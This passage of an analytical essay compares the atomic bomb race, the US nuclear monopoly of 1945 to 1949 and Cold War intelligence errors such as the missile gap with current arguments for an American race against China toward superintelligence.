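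A **deterrent-only commitment** would have allowed the government to build the bomb but use it only in reply to a German one. Frisch and Peierls had proposed something close to this. It would have cost as much as the actual project, and the weapon would still have existed at the end. But with deterrence as the only purpose, the official reason for continuing would have disappeared along with the German threat. The commitment had two weaknesses. The Allies would eventually have had to reveal the bomb, because a secret weapon deters nobody, and Roosevelt and Churchill could easily have broken a private promise once the bomb was ready.

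A **stopping rule** was the only one of these safeguards that officials could have added with almost no disruption to a project already under way. In 1942 Roosevelt could have ordered a review at the end of each year by people who did not work for Groves and who had access to British intelligence. They would have estimated Germany's chances of building a bomb and weighed them against the cost and danger of going on. If the chances were too low, the project would have gone back to research unless the president approved a new purpose in writing. He might well have approved finishing the bomb for use against Japan, so the rule would have forced him to decide but could not have guaranteed that the work would stop.

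Research without production would have made it easiest to stop, because there would have been no large factories to justify and no bomb ready to use. It would also have left the Allies most exposed if Germany had been close to building a bomb. For a government unwilling to take that risk in 1942, the best combination was to start production, share all intelligence with its ally and set a date for a review. At the end of 1943, reviewers would have found that the project had spent about $360 million and had hardly begun to make fissile material.

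## What the United States gained by being first, 1945 to 1949

Nobody carried out such a review, and Germany had surrendered before the United States had a bomb. The United States was then the only country with one for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. If building a powerful technology first gives a country a decisive advantage, as some people now expect of superintelligence, the American monopoly should have provided one.

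### A monopoly with few bombs

The size of the stockpile was secret at the time. The figures below come from DOE (1993), a US Department of Energy fact sheet.

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs built that year | Total yield (megatons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, from 6 bombs in 1945 to 235 in 1949. In both series, most of the bombs were added in the last two years, so the United States had the fewest when the Soviet Union was furthest from having any.

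The Air Force would also have struggled to deliver atomic bombs. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* (Avey 2019) reports that until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry one, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one weapon. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack in which no crew hit its target. Half of the 303 runs missed by more than three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to be effective.

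Very few Americans knew this. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes McMahon as saying that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer. People who argued in public about how to use the monopoly therefore had to guess how strong it was.

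The Soviet Union had much stronger ground forces in Europe. The British estimated in March 1949 that the Western powers could muster about ten divisions there, while the Soviet army had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and well over a hundred more at home. American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun the continent within about six months. They intended to retreat, bomb Soviet industry and then fight their way back, much as the Allies had against Germany. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that the United States could not win a war just by dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities.

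In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway describes a later study at the Russian weapons laboratory, which similarly found that even the thousand or so American bombs of 1953 could not have won a war. By 1957 the United States had thousands of weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. But it gained that power only after the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too.

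### What the monopoly deterred and what it failed to compel

The American nuclear monopoly probably helped deter rivals from doing something new but did very little to compel them to give up what they already had or wanted.

Stalin was cautious wherever he risked fighting American forces. On 16 August 1945 he asked Truman for an occupation zone in Japan. Truman refused, and by 27 August the Soviet military had forbidden its ships and aircraft to go near Hokkaido, the northernmost main island. In 1946 Stalin withdrew his troops from Iran, after some delay, and dropped a demand for control of the Turkish Straits.

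Avey attributes this restraint partly to the bomb. Stalin's generals worried that once the United States had ten or fifteen bombs, it could use them against the main Soviet cities in a war, and Stalin later said that even a few could destroy Moscow. He was also careful because the last war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people, and he wanted time to rebuild before the next one, which he expected in twenty or thirty years.

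In June 1948 Stalin nevertheless blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, hoping to stop the United States, Britain and France from creating a West German state. Simple deterrence theory suggests that he should have waited, since his own bomb was only about a year away. He evidently thought that by then the new state would be too hard to undo.

Stalin enforced the blockade cautiously. His forces left the air corridors open, did not jam the radars that guided the airlift, and let food and coal into the western sectors from the surrounding Soviet zone. In May 1949 he lifted the blockade in return for little more than a conference, and the creation of the West German state went ahead.

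It is hard to say how much of this caution came from fear of the bomb. The United States sent sixty B-29s to Britain in July 1948, but none of them could carry atomic weapons, and Soviet officials probably knew it. Avey concedes there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin. They did expect any war with the United States to become nuclear, so the bomb may well have kept them from escalating, though nobody has proved it.

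There is better evidence that the monopoly failed to win concessions. James Byrnes, now Secretary of State, had hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet government easier to deal with. At the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, was deliberately stubborn. Stalin believed that if he gave way once, the Americans would go on intimidating him. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that by December Byrnes had seen that the bomb was not helping him negotiate, and he was ready to try cooperation. The monopoly did not loosen Stalin's hold on Eastern Europe either.

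Holloway concludes that the bomb made the Soviet Union more careful about war but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. He thinks the bomb gave Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. That was a gain, but it did not depend on an American monopoly, since the alliance continued after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

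The Soviet test that ended the monopoly also had limited effects. Four weeks after it, the Soviet leadership told Kim Il Sung of North Korea not to attack the South. In January 1950, Stalin agreed to support an attack. The Soviet Union had enough plutonium at the time for only about three bombs, counting the one it had tested. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China mattered more to this decision than the Soviet bomb did. The clearest effect of the test was Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, which he announced five months later.

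### How the project helped the Soviet Union

The Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union a reason to build a bomb, proof that one would work and a design to copy.

Before Hiroshima, the Soviet effort was small. Stalin had approved research in September 1942, but Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, doubted that it could produce anything during the war. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, asked for about 400 more people. Holloway estimates that the project then employed at most a thousand people, about as many as the German project.

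On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb a crash programme. "The balance has been broken," he told his scientists, and he promised that a Soviet bomb would remove "the great danger". By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it. Stalin had accepted the race rationale on much better evidence than Roosevelt had in 1942, because the United States had just destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, while Germany had no bomb programme when Roosevelt acted.

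Soviet spies had been reporting on British and American work since 1941. That October John Cairncross, a British official, passed on the MAUD Committee's findings, but the Soviet government did nothing with them for a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Beria suspected that information this good was a trap. American analysts made a similar mistake when they treated reassuring German papers as a possible deception.

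The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, who had once searched German journals with Peierls for signs of a bomb. He joined the British team at Los Alamos in 1944 and told the Soviets about the stray neutrons that make plutonium difficult to use. Soviet scientists could not have discovered this themselves, because they had no plutonium to test. He also gave them a detailed description of the implosion bomb used on Nagasaki. Theodore Hall, who also worked on the bomb, supplied specifications of the same weapon, according to *Atomic spies* (2019). The second account was probably useful to Beria, who was suspicious and could compare it with Fuchs's.

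Kurchatov had to hide where the information came from, and many of his colleagues assumed that another Soviet group had done the work. Yulii Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, told Holloway that they copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

Most estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviets are between one and two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for Fuchs's spying in November 1950, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates of about two years for all the spies together. Belfield goes further in *Are you really in a race?*, writing that only immense espionage allowed the Soviets to catch up in four years.

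The lower estimates are more convincing, because stolen documents could not replace uranium or factories. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough ore. Khariton had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany that spring, and Kurchatov estimated that this alone saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Later, problems shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year. The Soviet test came twenty months after the government's original target, but several years before the date the CIA had thought probable.

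Soviet uranium enrichment also provides a rough check, since the plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Without the implosion design, Soviet scientists would have had to work it out themselves or wait for enough enriched uranium to make a simpler bomb. Waiting would have delayed their first test by about two years.

Two more years of monopoly would probably not have given the United States a decisive advantage. The country had 438 bombs in 1951, and the Russian study later concluded that even more than twice that many would be too few to win a war.

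### International control

Some American officials saw early that the atomic monopoly would be short and proposed to trade it for something permanent. In August 1945 Stimson concluded that trying to use it to dictate Soviet policy was bound to fail. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) quotes his later warning that it might cause an arms race "of a rather desperate character".

The most detailed plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had headed a federal power agency. Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote it. They thought inspectors could not reliably catch a government secretly making bombs in its own plants, so they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines, refineries and dangerous plants. Any country found running one itself would then plainly be breaking the rules.

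The authority would have spread its plants among several countries, so no country would have had a large head start if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. It would also have supplied national power stations with "denatured" material, which the consultants wrongly thought would be useless for bombs. The United States could have kept its bombs and gone on making them until the authority was working, and would then have handed them over in stages.

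Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. In June 1946 Baruch offered a version under which violators would be punished swiftly and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. His version also returned mining and refining to private companies and put a survey of Soviet uranium resources first. *Liminal 1946* (2013) notes that Oppenheimer and others deeply resented the changes.

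Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would ban atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, and would punish violators under its own laws. The Security Council veto would remain.

Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources while the United States still had its bombs and could back out. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its only counterweight to the Soviet army without a reliable way to know whether Stalin was building a bomb. The dispute over the veto attracted more attention but mattered less, because the only real sanction against a great power, whatever the voting rules, was war.

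On 31 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which amounted to a veto. The forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* dates the end of the opportunity to the Soviet test of 1949, but according to OSTI's *International Control*, by early 1947 the plan already had no chance of adoption.

A more generous American offer would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that several causes were each enough to produce the failure, and find that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Documents from Stalin's files suggest the same. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Stalin and Molotov as following the talks closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or even desirable.

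Holloway began his research sympathetic to Niels Bohr, who had urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to approach Stalin before the bomb was ready. He came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. But he still thinks Truman should have spoken openly to Stalin at Potsdam, as the Interim Committee had advised, and that this might have reduced the mistrust. Between Hiroshima and June 1946, the American and Soviet governments discussed how to organise the UN talks but never discussed what the bomb meant for their relations.

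### Ultimatum and preventive war

The other way to make the lead permanent was to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, by threatening it with war or attacking it. The best-known advocate was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who disliked the weapon. In his first article about it, *The Bomb and Civilization* (1945), he called Hiroshima a combination of "scientific triumph with political and moral failure".

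Russell reasoned that if a confrontation with the Soviet Union was coming anyway, it would be less terrible while only one side had the bomb. In October 1947 he told an audience in Amsterdam that once the Soviet Union had a store of atomic bombs, a war would destroy Western Europe, according to the news agency NZPA. He expected Soviet troops to occupy the continent and American aircraft to bomb it, while the Soviet Union bombed Britain.

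Scholars still disagree about what Russell recommended. Perkins (1994) distinguishes calling for war now or soon from the position he attributes to Russell, that the West ought to fight unless the Soviet Union, under threat of war, accepted international control. Russell hoped the threat would be enough. But when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated a preventive war against Soviet Russia, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." The Spectator (1996), which quotes the exchange, adds that he changed his mind only after the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb.

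Perkins's distinction matters more for judging Russell's intentions than for judging the policy. A government that issues an ultimatum has to be ready to carry out its threat, so the risk of war is at least the chance that the other side refuses. Stalin's approach after Hiroshima was to show that threats did not work on him. If there was an even chance that he would refuse, a sincere ultimatum carried an even chance of a third world war.

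The United States was also badly placed to win such a war. In 1946 and 1947, when an attack would have done most to prevent a Soviet bomb, the country had at most 13 bombs and a few dozen aircraft to carry them. The Soviet army could have responded by taking Western Europe, which American policy was trying to protect. By 1949 the stockpile was large enough to do enormous damage, but the Joint Chiefs' committee did not expect it to bring victory.

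American leaders had little wish to try. They were demobilising, the public was tired of war, and few senior officials thought Stalin would deliberately start one. Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime. In September 1948 he approved a policy of being ready to use them in war, but told his defence secretary he prayed he would never have to make such a decision again.

The Americans would not give up the monopoly without guarantees that Stalin refused to provide, and they would not kill millions of people to keep it. Both choices were reasonable, but together they meant that the lead was bound to run out. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some of the spies may have acted to prevent a Western attack on a defenceless Soviet Union. If so, they were guarding against an attack that the American government turned out not to want, much as the Manhattan Project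 had guarded against a German bomb that did not exist.

### If the bomb had come later

Walker argues that without the fear of a German bomb there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no arms race immediately afterwards. The claim about 1945 is convincing. Without that fear, the project is unlikely to have started as early or recruited as many determined refugees, and even a few months' delay would have meant no bomb that summer.

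Belfield more ambitiously suggests a delay of perhaps a decade, past Stalin's death and into a time when the bomb might have been easier to control. He argues that the United States would have found it harder to justify such spending in peacetime. Without Hiroshima, Stalin would not have had an American bomb to match or a finished design to copy.

The delay would probably have been shorter, because physicists in several countries were already working on the same problem. In 1941 Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, using a method that Peierls had published. The German invasion interrupted their work, but they retained the knowledge. After the war, British scientists might also have resumed the project that their government had approved in 1941.

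Governments were also still willing to spend on weapons in peacetime. With much of his country in ruins, Stalin invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines for a war he thought was decades away. He also had spies in Britain, so he would probably have heard about any serious British or American project and started his own. A later sprint could then have begun in much the same way, with better evidence of a rival.

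The actual Soviet project took four years as a crash programme, and would have taken five or six without the one or two years that espionage saved. If some government had begun a similar effort between 1946 and 1948, as relations worsened, it would have had a bomb roughly between 1951 and 1954, six to nine years after the actual first bomb in 1945. Britain tested its first in October 1952, though its scientists had the benefit of having worked at Los Alamos. Stalin died in March 1953, slightly past the middle of the estimated range, so the first bomb would have been a little more likely to come before his death than after it.

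A later bomb might not have been easier to control, either. Stalin's successors came to see nuclear war as unacceptable, but Holloway connects that change with the hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s, which could not have happened without fission bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe think the recent war and the fear of atomic weapons made governments willing to consider unusually radical plans in 1946. If the first bomb had instead been built in secret during a crisis like the Korean War, possibly by the Soviet Union, leaders might have been less willing to talk and more tempted to use it before they understood its effects.

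A delay of six to nine years is long enough to matter in the decision model, which counts only the danger that the American project added. But that added danger would still be much smaller than the total danger of living with nuclear weapons, because the world would probably have faced most of it anyway.

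## Judging whether a rival is racing, from the missile gap to China and AI

Germany was not racing for the bomb, but we cannot tell from one case how often fears of a racing rival are mistaken. Between 1945 and 1961, American analysts badly misjudged three Soviet weapons programmes. They expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and far more bombers and missiles than the Soviet Union built.

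### Bombers

At a 1955 air display, Western observers saw what looked like about 20 Soviet Bison heavy bombers fly past in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, these were apparently the same 10 aircraft going round again, and probably the only ones in existence. Because some of any air force's bombers are always out of service, analysts assumed that 20 in the air meant up to 40 in all, so their count was up to four times the real number before they made any forecast.

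The forecasts then rose quickly, because analysts took the display as a sign of a crash programme. In a March 1956 estimate, they reasoned that Soviet leaders would need to be able to strike American nuclear forces and could not yet rely on missiles, so they would put substantial effort into long-range bombers. The analysts admitted that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did, building fewer than 100 Bisons. By 1958 better methods and new sources, including photographs from U-2 spy planes, had brought the estimates close to reality.

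Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* describes the growth of the American fleet to more than 2,500 bombers as a response to this "bomber gap". Fear of Soviet bombers probably explains only part of that growth, since the American B-47 jet bomber had entered service two years before the display.

### Missiles

The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The United States had no fully successful ICBM test until late 1958. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country had organised mass production of the missiles. American planners feared that a large Soviet force could destroy most of their bombers on the ground and so prevent retaliation.

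In 1960, American intelligence agencies could not agree on how many missiles the Soviets would soon have. Bird and Bird find in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the agencies had little evidence beyond a few test flights and rough guesses about factory capacity.

| Source | Soviet ICBM force in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | About 200 missiles |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | Between the Air Force figure and the Army and Navy figure |
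| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | About 50 missiles |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 launchers |
| Other agencies, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later finding on the first Soviet model | 4 launchers at one site |

The Air Force gave the highest figures, and a large Soviet threat would have helped it win more of the defence budget. But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same money and had reason to keep their figures low. Their forecast was also far too high, so self-interest does not explain the whole error.

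The mistake was hard to correct because one photograph could reveal a missile base, but analysts had to search everywhere a base might be to show that there were no others. President Eisenhower stopped the U-2 flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. In April 1960 a small group of service and intelligence analysts reported that the only operational Soviet site was the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, but the agencies went on forecasting a large force. That August the first fully successful Corona reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

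U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missiles in September 1961, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has published. They still had good coverage of only a little more than half the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and the Air Force dissented from the estimate.

Belfield writes that the estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four missiles, against about forty American ones. His source is Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The estimate was less exact than that, but a later one confirmed that the Soviets had deployed their first model on only four launchers. The U.S. State Department has published both estimates.

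Ellsberg thought the new figures had virtually demolished the idea that the Soviet Union was bent on world conquest, because its leaders had passed up their one chance to build a disarming force. The documents support the narrower conclusion that the Americans had misjudged Soviet timing more than Soviet ambition. Analysts in 1961 believed the Soviets had decided not to deploy many of their cumbersome first ICBMs so that they could develop a better one. They also counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. By mid-1964 the estimated number of Soviet ICBM launchers had risen to more than 200.

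### Biological weapons

Soviet leaders may have made a similar mistake about the United States. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield attributes this at least partly to a false Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating.

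American intelligence had encouraged that belief. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe a covert American campaign in the late 1960s to make the Soviets think that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' review of their book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" and argue that, at a minimum, Soviet officials appear to have produced more of an anthrax weapon because they thought the Americans were doing the same, as the Bangor Daily News reported in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

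The false belief is less likely to have caused the whole programme, since Soviet work on biological weapons had begun in the 1920s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision to expand the programme between 1969 and 1971 and gives another motive. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and its scientists stressed the military uses of genetic engineering to get the new techniques adopted. The archives are closed, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish why the leadership wanted the weapons. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a mistaken race than the missile gap, but it does suggest that a government can frighten its rival into an arms build-up by deceiving it.

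### The Soviet atomic bomb

American analysts made the opposite error about the Soviet bomb. Steury (2005) remarks in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that their projections became "more precise but less accurate". In October 1946 they expected the bomb to be ready for production between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

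The analysts based their estimate on the shortage of uranium. The Soviet Union had no known high-grade ore, and the American and British governments had taken control of foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. But early in 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. So much calcium of that purity could only be for making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of metal. The analysts' figures for Soviet ore could not support such a large project, so they decided that it must be going badly. In fact, Soviet engineers were using poorer ore from the Urals.

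In the discussion by Jackson and colleagues, Nancy Gallagher argues that officials such as Groves had a motive for believing Soviet science was slow, because the prospect of a long American monopoly strengthened their case for competing with the Soviet Union instead of cooperating with it. Several scientists and diplomats had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949, but they had since lost their influence. When American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, at first refused to believe it had happened.

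Analysts overestimated Germany's bomb program and underestimated the Soviet Union's for much the same reason. Where they lacked information, they relied on their opinion of the rival's scientists, whom they admired in Germany and thought backward in the Soviet Union. An official who had learned from the Manhattan Project only that Americans exaggerate their rivals would have been just as surprised by the Soviet atomic test in 1949.

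### Were the cases chosen to fit?

The philosopher Stefan Schubert raised this problem in a comment on Belfield's essay. Belfield had mentioned the Soviet bomb as an example of underestimating a rival, but he drew his lessons from two races that turned out to be mistaken. Schubert suggested surveying all the relevant cases to see whether people generally overestimate their enemies.

Belfield accepted that his essay could not establish a general pattern. He had chosen the two cases for their outcome and relied mainly on two books. He replied that he wanted to give readers a memorable warning, so that anyone about to support a sprint would first check whether they were in Ellsberg's position.

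This is a fair reply, but it limits what the essay can support. Suppose governments fear that a rival is racing in twenty cases and are right in twelve. A writer who describes two of the eight false alarms could get every fact right and still leave readers thinking such fears are usually groundless. The advice to check is sound however common false alarms are. But someone deciding how much evidence to require before believing that a rival is racing needs to know how often past alarms were right.

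A fair sample would include every case in a given period in which officials seriously considered a crash programme because a rival might be ahead, whether or not they started one. It would also include rival programmes that officials underestimated, or it would miss surprises like the Soviet atomic test of 1949. For each case, researchers would record what officials believed, and when, before checking what the rival was doing. They would score beliefs about the rival's aims separately from beliefs about its speed, because the missile gap shows that officials can be much more wrong about one than the other. Some cases would remain unusable, such as the Soviet biological weapons decision, which nobody can score properly while Russia keeps the records closed.

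In 2022 Belfield called the frequency of such mistakes an open question. He expected overestimates to be more common, since cautious officials prefer to err on that side and arms makers profit from fear. That guess seems reasonable, but false alarms can do harm. Joshua Rovner cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a war that a false alarm encouraged.

### The case for racing China

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program". Rendall and colleagues quote its description of the programme as "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans.

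Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a longer argument for racing that June. He expected AI to speed up AI research so much that whoever led could soon have superintelligence, and perhaps with it the means to disarm a nuclear power. He feared that a dictatorship with such a system could make totalitarian rule permanent. He therefore wanted the United States to compete fiercely, use part of its lead to make the technology safe, and then organise an international safety regime from a position of strength.

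This argument requires more than a strong Chinese AI industry. If the United States slows down, China must be close enough to win and determined enough to keep going. The American lead must also be long enough for the United States to spend part of it on safety. These conditions are hard to meet together, because a lead of only a few months leaves little time to spare, and with a lead of several years there is much less reason to hurry.

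President Trump's administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance". In September 2026 Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else. American scientists in 1942, by contrast, were afraid because they believed they were behind. A country that is ahead can spend more time finding out what its rival is doing, but the administration has cited the danger of losing ground as a reason not to regulate AI.

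### The evidence on China

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not obviously talk or act in public as if they were trying to get there first. They also point out that the American government has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, which it would hardly do if it were convinced that it was in such a race. For instance, it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

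In a 2026 chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the story of a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who cite his work, add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat, as the Air Force did in 1960.

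This is a good reason to examine the claims closely, but it does not show that they are false. Most of the physicists who warned about Germany in 1939 had no budget to protect, but they were wrong about how close the danger was. A company that profits from fear of China could still be right about China. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, so they also have a position to defend, and they rely largely on public behaviour, which would reveal little about a secret programme.

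Computing capacity is easier to measure than intentions. In 2022 Belfield cited research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, on how far the United States and its allies dominated the computer chip supply chain. That dominance would make it hard for China to win a race that depended on computing power, though the research is several years old and selling China chips like the H200 would narrow the gap.

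The Soviet bomb is a reason not to rely on this evidence alone. In 1949 American analysts were confident that a uranium shortage and export controls would hold the Soviet Union back, but Soviet engineers learned to use low-grade ore. Chinese engineers may likewise find ways around a shortage of chips. If reports suggest that they have, analysts should investigate those reports instead of explaining them away, as their predecessors did with the calcium from Bitterfeld.

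Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are some months behind the strongest publicly released American models. The lag is short enough to worry someone who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. It is also an imprecise measure of the gap between the two countries, because the leading American laboratories have stronger models they have not released, and Chinese laboratories may too.

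Chinese companies' open release of their models may be better evidence of China's aims than their lag is. A government that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage would probably not let its companies publish their best work. Open release is therefore some evidence that the state isn't racing to build superintelligence, much as the German physicists' published papers were evidence against a German bomb. But a company may publish one model to win customers while the state develops another in secret.

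The Chinese government's stated aims are ambitious but mostly economic. Its 2017 plan was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through industry and public services. Some companies have more ambitious aims. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to artificial superintelligence, and the next month NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about the subject. Government plans are therefore only part of the evidence, but anyone who relies only on company executives may mistake a business strategy for a national one.

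On the public evidence, some Chinese companies are pursuing superintelligence and the government wants a powerful AI industry, but there is little sign of a government crash programme to reach superintelligence first. Officials with secret intelligence may know better, but they may also be overconfident. Ellsberg, who later wrote, "My clearances had been my undoing," was overconfident about the missile gap because he had read the classified estimates.

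### Competition between companies

Public evidence is enough to show that AI companies are racing each other. They sell similar products to the same customers, and there are many developers besides the best-known ones. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes under way in 37 countries.

People often use evidence of this commercial race to argue that the two countries are racing, but the two races have different remedies. A law can slow every company in one country at once, so American companies racing each other do not need China's agreement to stop safely. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes control such pressures within a state, but that this is much harder between states.

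The two kinds of rivalry are still connected. Chinese open models compete with American ones for customers, and a law that slowed only American companies would shorten their lead. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Whether this is a good argument against a particular rule depends on how much the rule would shorten the lead and whether the Chinese government intends to use the opportunity. A company that makes this argument should be able to give evidence on both points.

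### How a belief in a race can create one

The Manhattan Project was secret and Germany knew little about it, so it did not provoke a German sprint, but the bombing of Hiroshima provoked a Soviet one. A public American sprint to superintelligence would give China good evidence of a rival programme where it might previously have had only rumours. If China responded with its own sprint, the Americans would take this as proof that they had been right to think China was racing.

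This changes the calculation behind the race rationale, because a country's own actions affect its rival's chance of success. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that China will sprint if the United States does not, and a 70 per cent chance if it does. Suppose also that a Chinese sprint would have a 50 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first if the United States were not sprinting, and a 25 per cent chance if it were. The overall chance that China sprints and gets there first is then 10 per cent (0.20 × 0.50) without an American sprint and 17.5 per cent (0.70 × 0.25) with one. The American sprint halves the chance that a Chinese sprint succeeds, but China's overall chance still rises because a Chinese sprint becomes three and a half times as likely.

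With these figures, an American sprint reduces the danger only if it leaves the chance of a Chinese sprint below 40 per cent. Someone who thinks China is already sprinting, or will whatever the United States does, can therefore reasonably favour racing, while someone who thinks China is undecided should be much more reluctant. They disagree about how China would react, and evidence of what it is doing today can only partly settle that.

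Correcting a mistaken estimate of a rival does not necessarily stop the race it started. The United States did not slow its missile programme in 1961 when it learned that the missile gap did not exist. That October, four days after Khrushchev withdrew an ultimatum over Germany, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, signalled in a public speech that the Americans knew they were ahead. Belfield suggests that the Soviets took the speech as a deliberate humiliation, which may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

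### What would show a sprint

Belfield recommends watching talent, computing power and government spending, in addition to using espionage and public sources. His example of a sprint to AGI has a yearly budget of 0.4 per cent of American GDP, the share the Manhattan Project took in its peak year. When he wrote in 2022, that share was about $84 billion. Each sign is useful only if it is much more likely during a government sprint than during ordinary commercial competition.

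| Observation in China | Why it would suggest a state sprint | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers from several companies stop publishing at about the same time | American physicists did this in 1940 | Companies protecting trade secrets |
| Officials take scarce chips from many companies and give them to one project | It would sacrifice business for speed | Rationing in a shortage |
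| All the leading companies stop releasing their best models | A state would not want to help its rivals | A decision to charge for access |
| A huge data centre opens with no commercial customers | Its owner does not need revenue | Other military or scientific work |
| State spending on one AI project rises sharply | The Manhattan Project grew this way | Industrial policy or national prestige |

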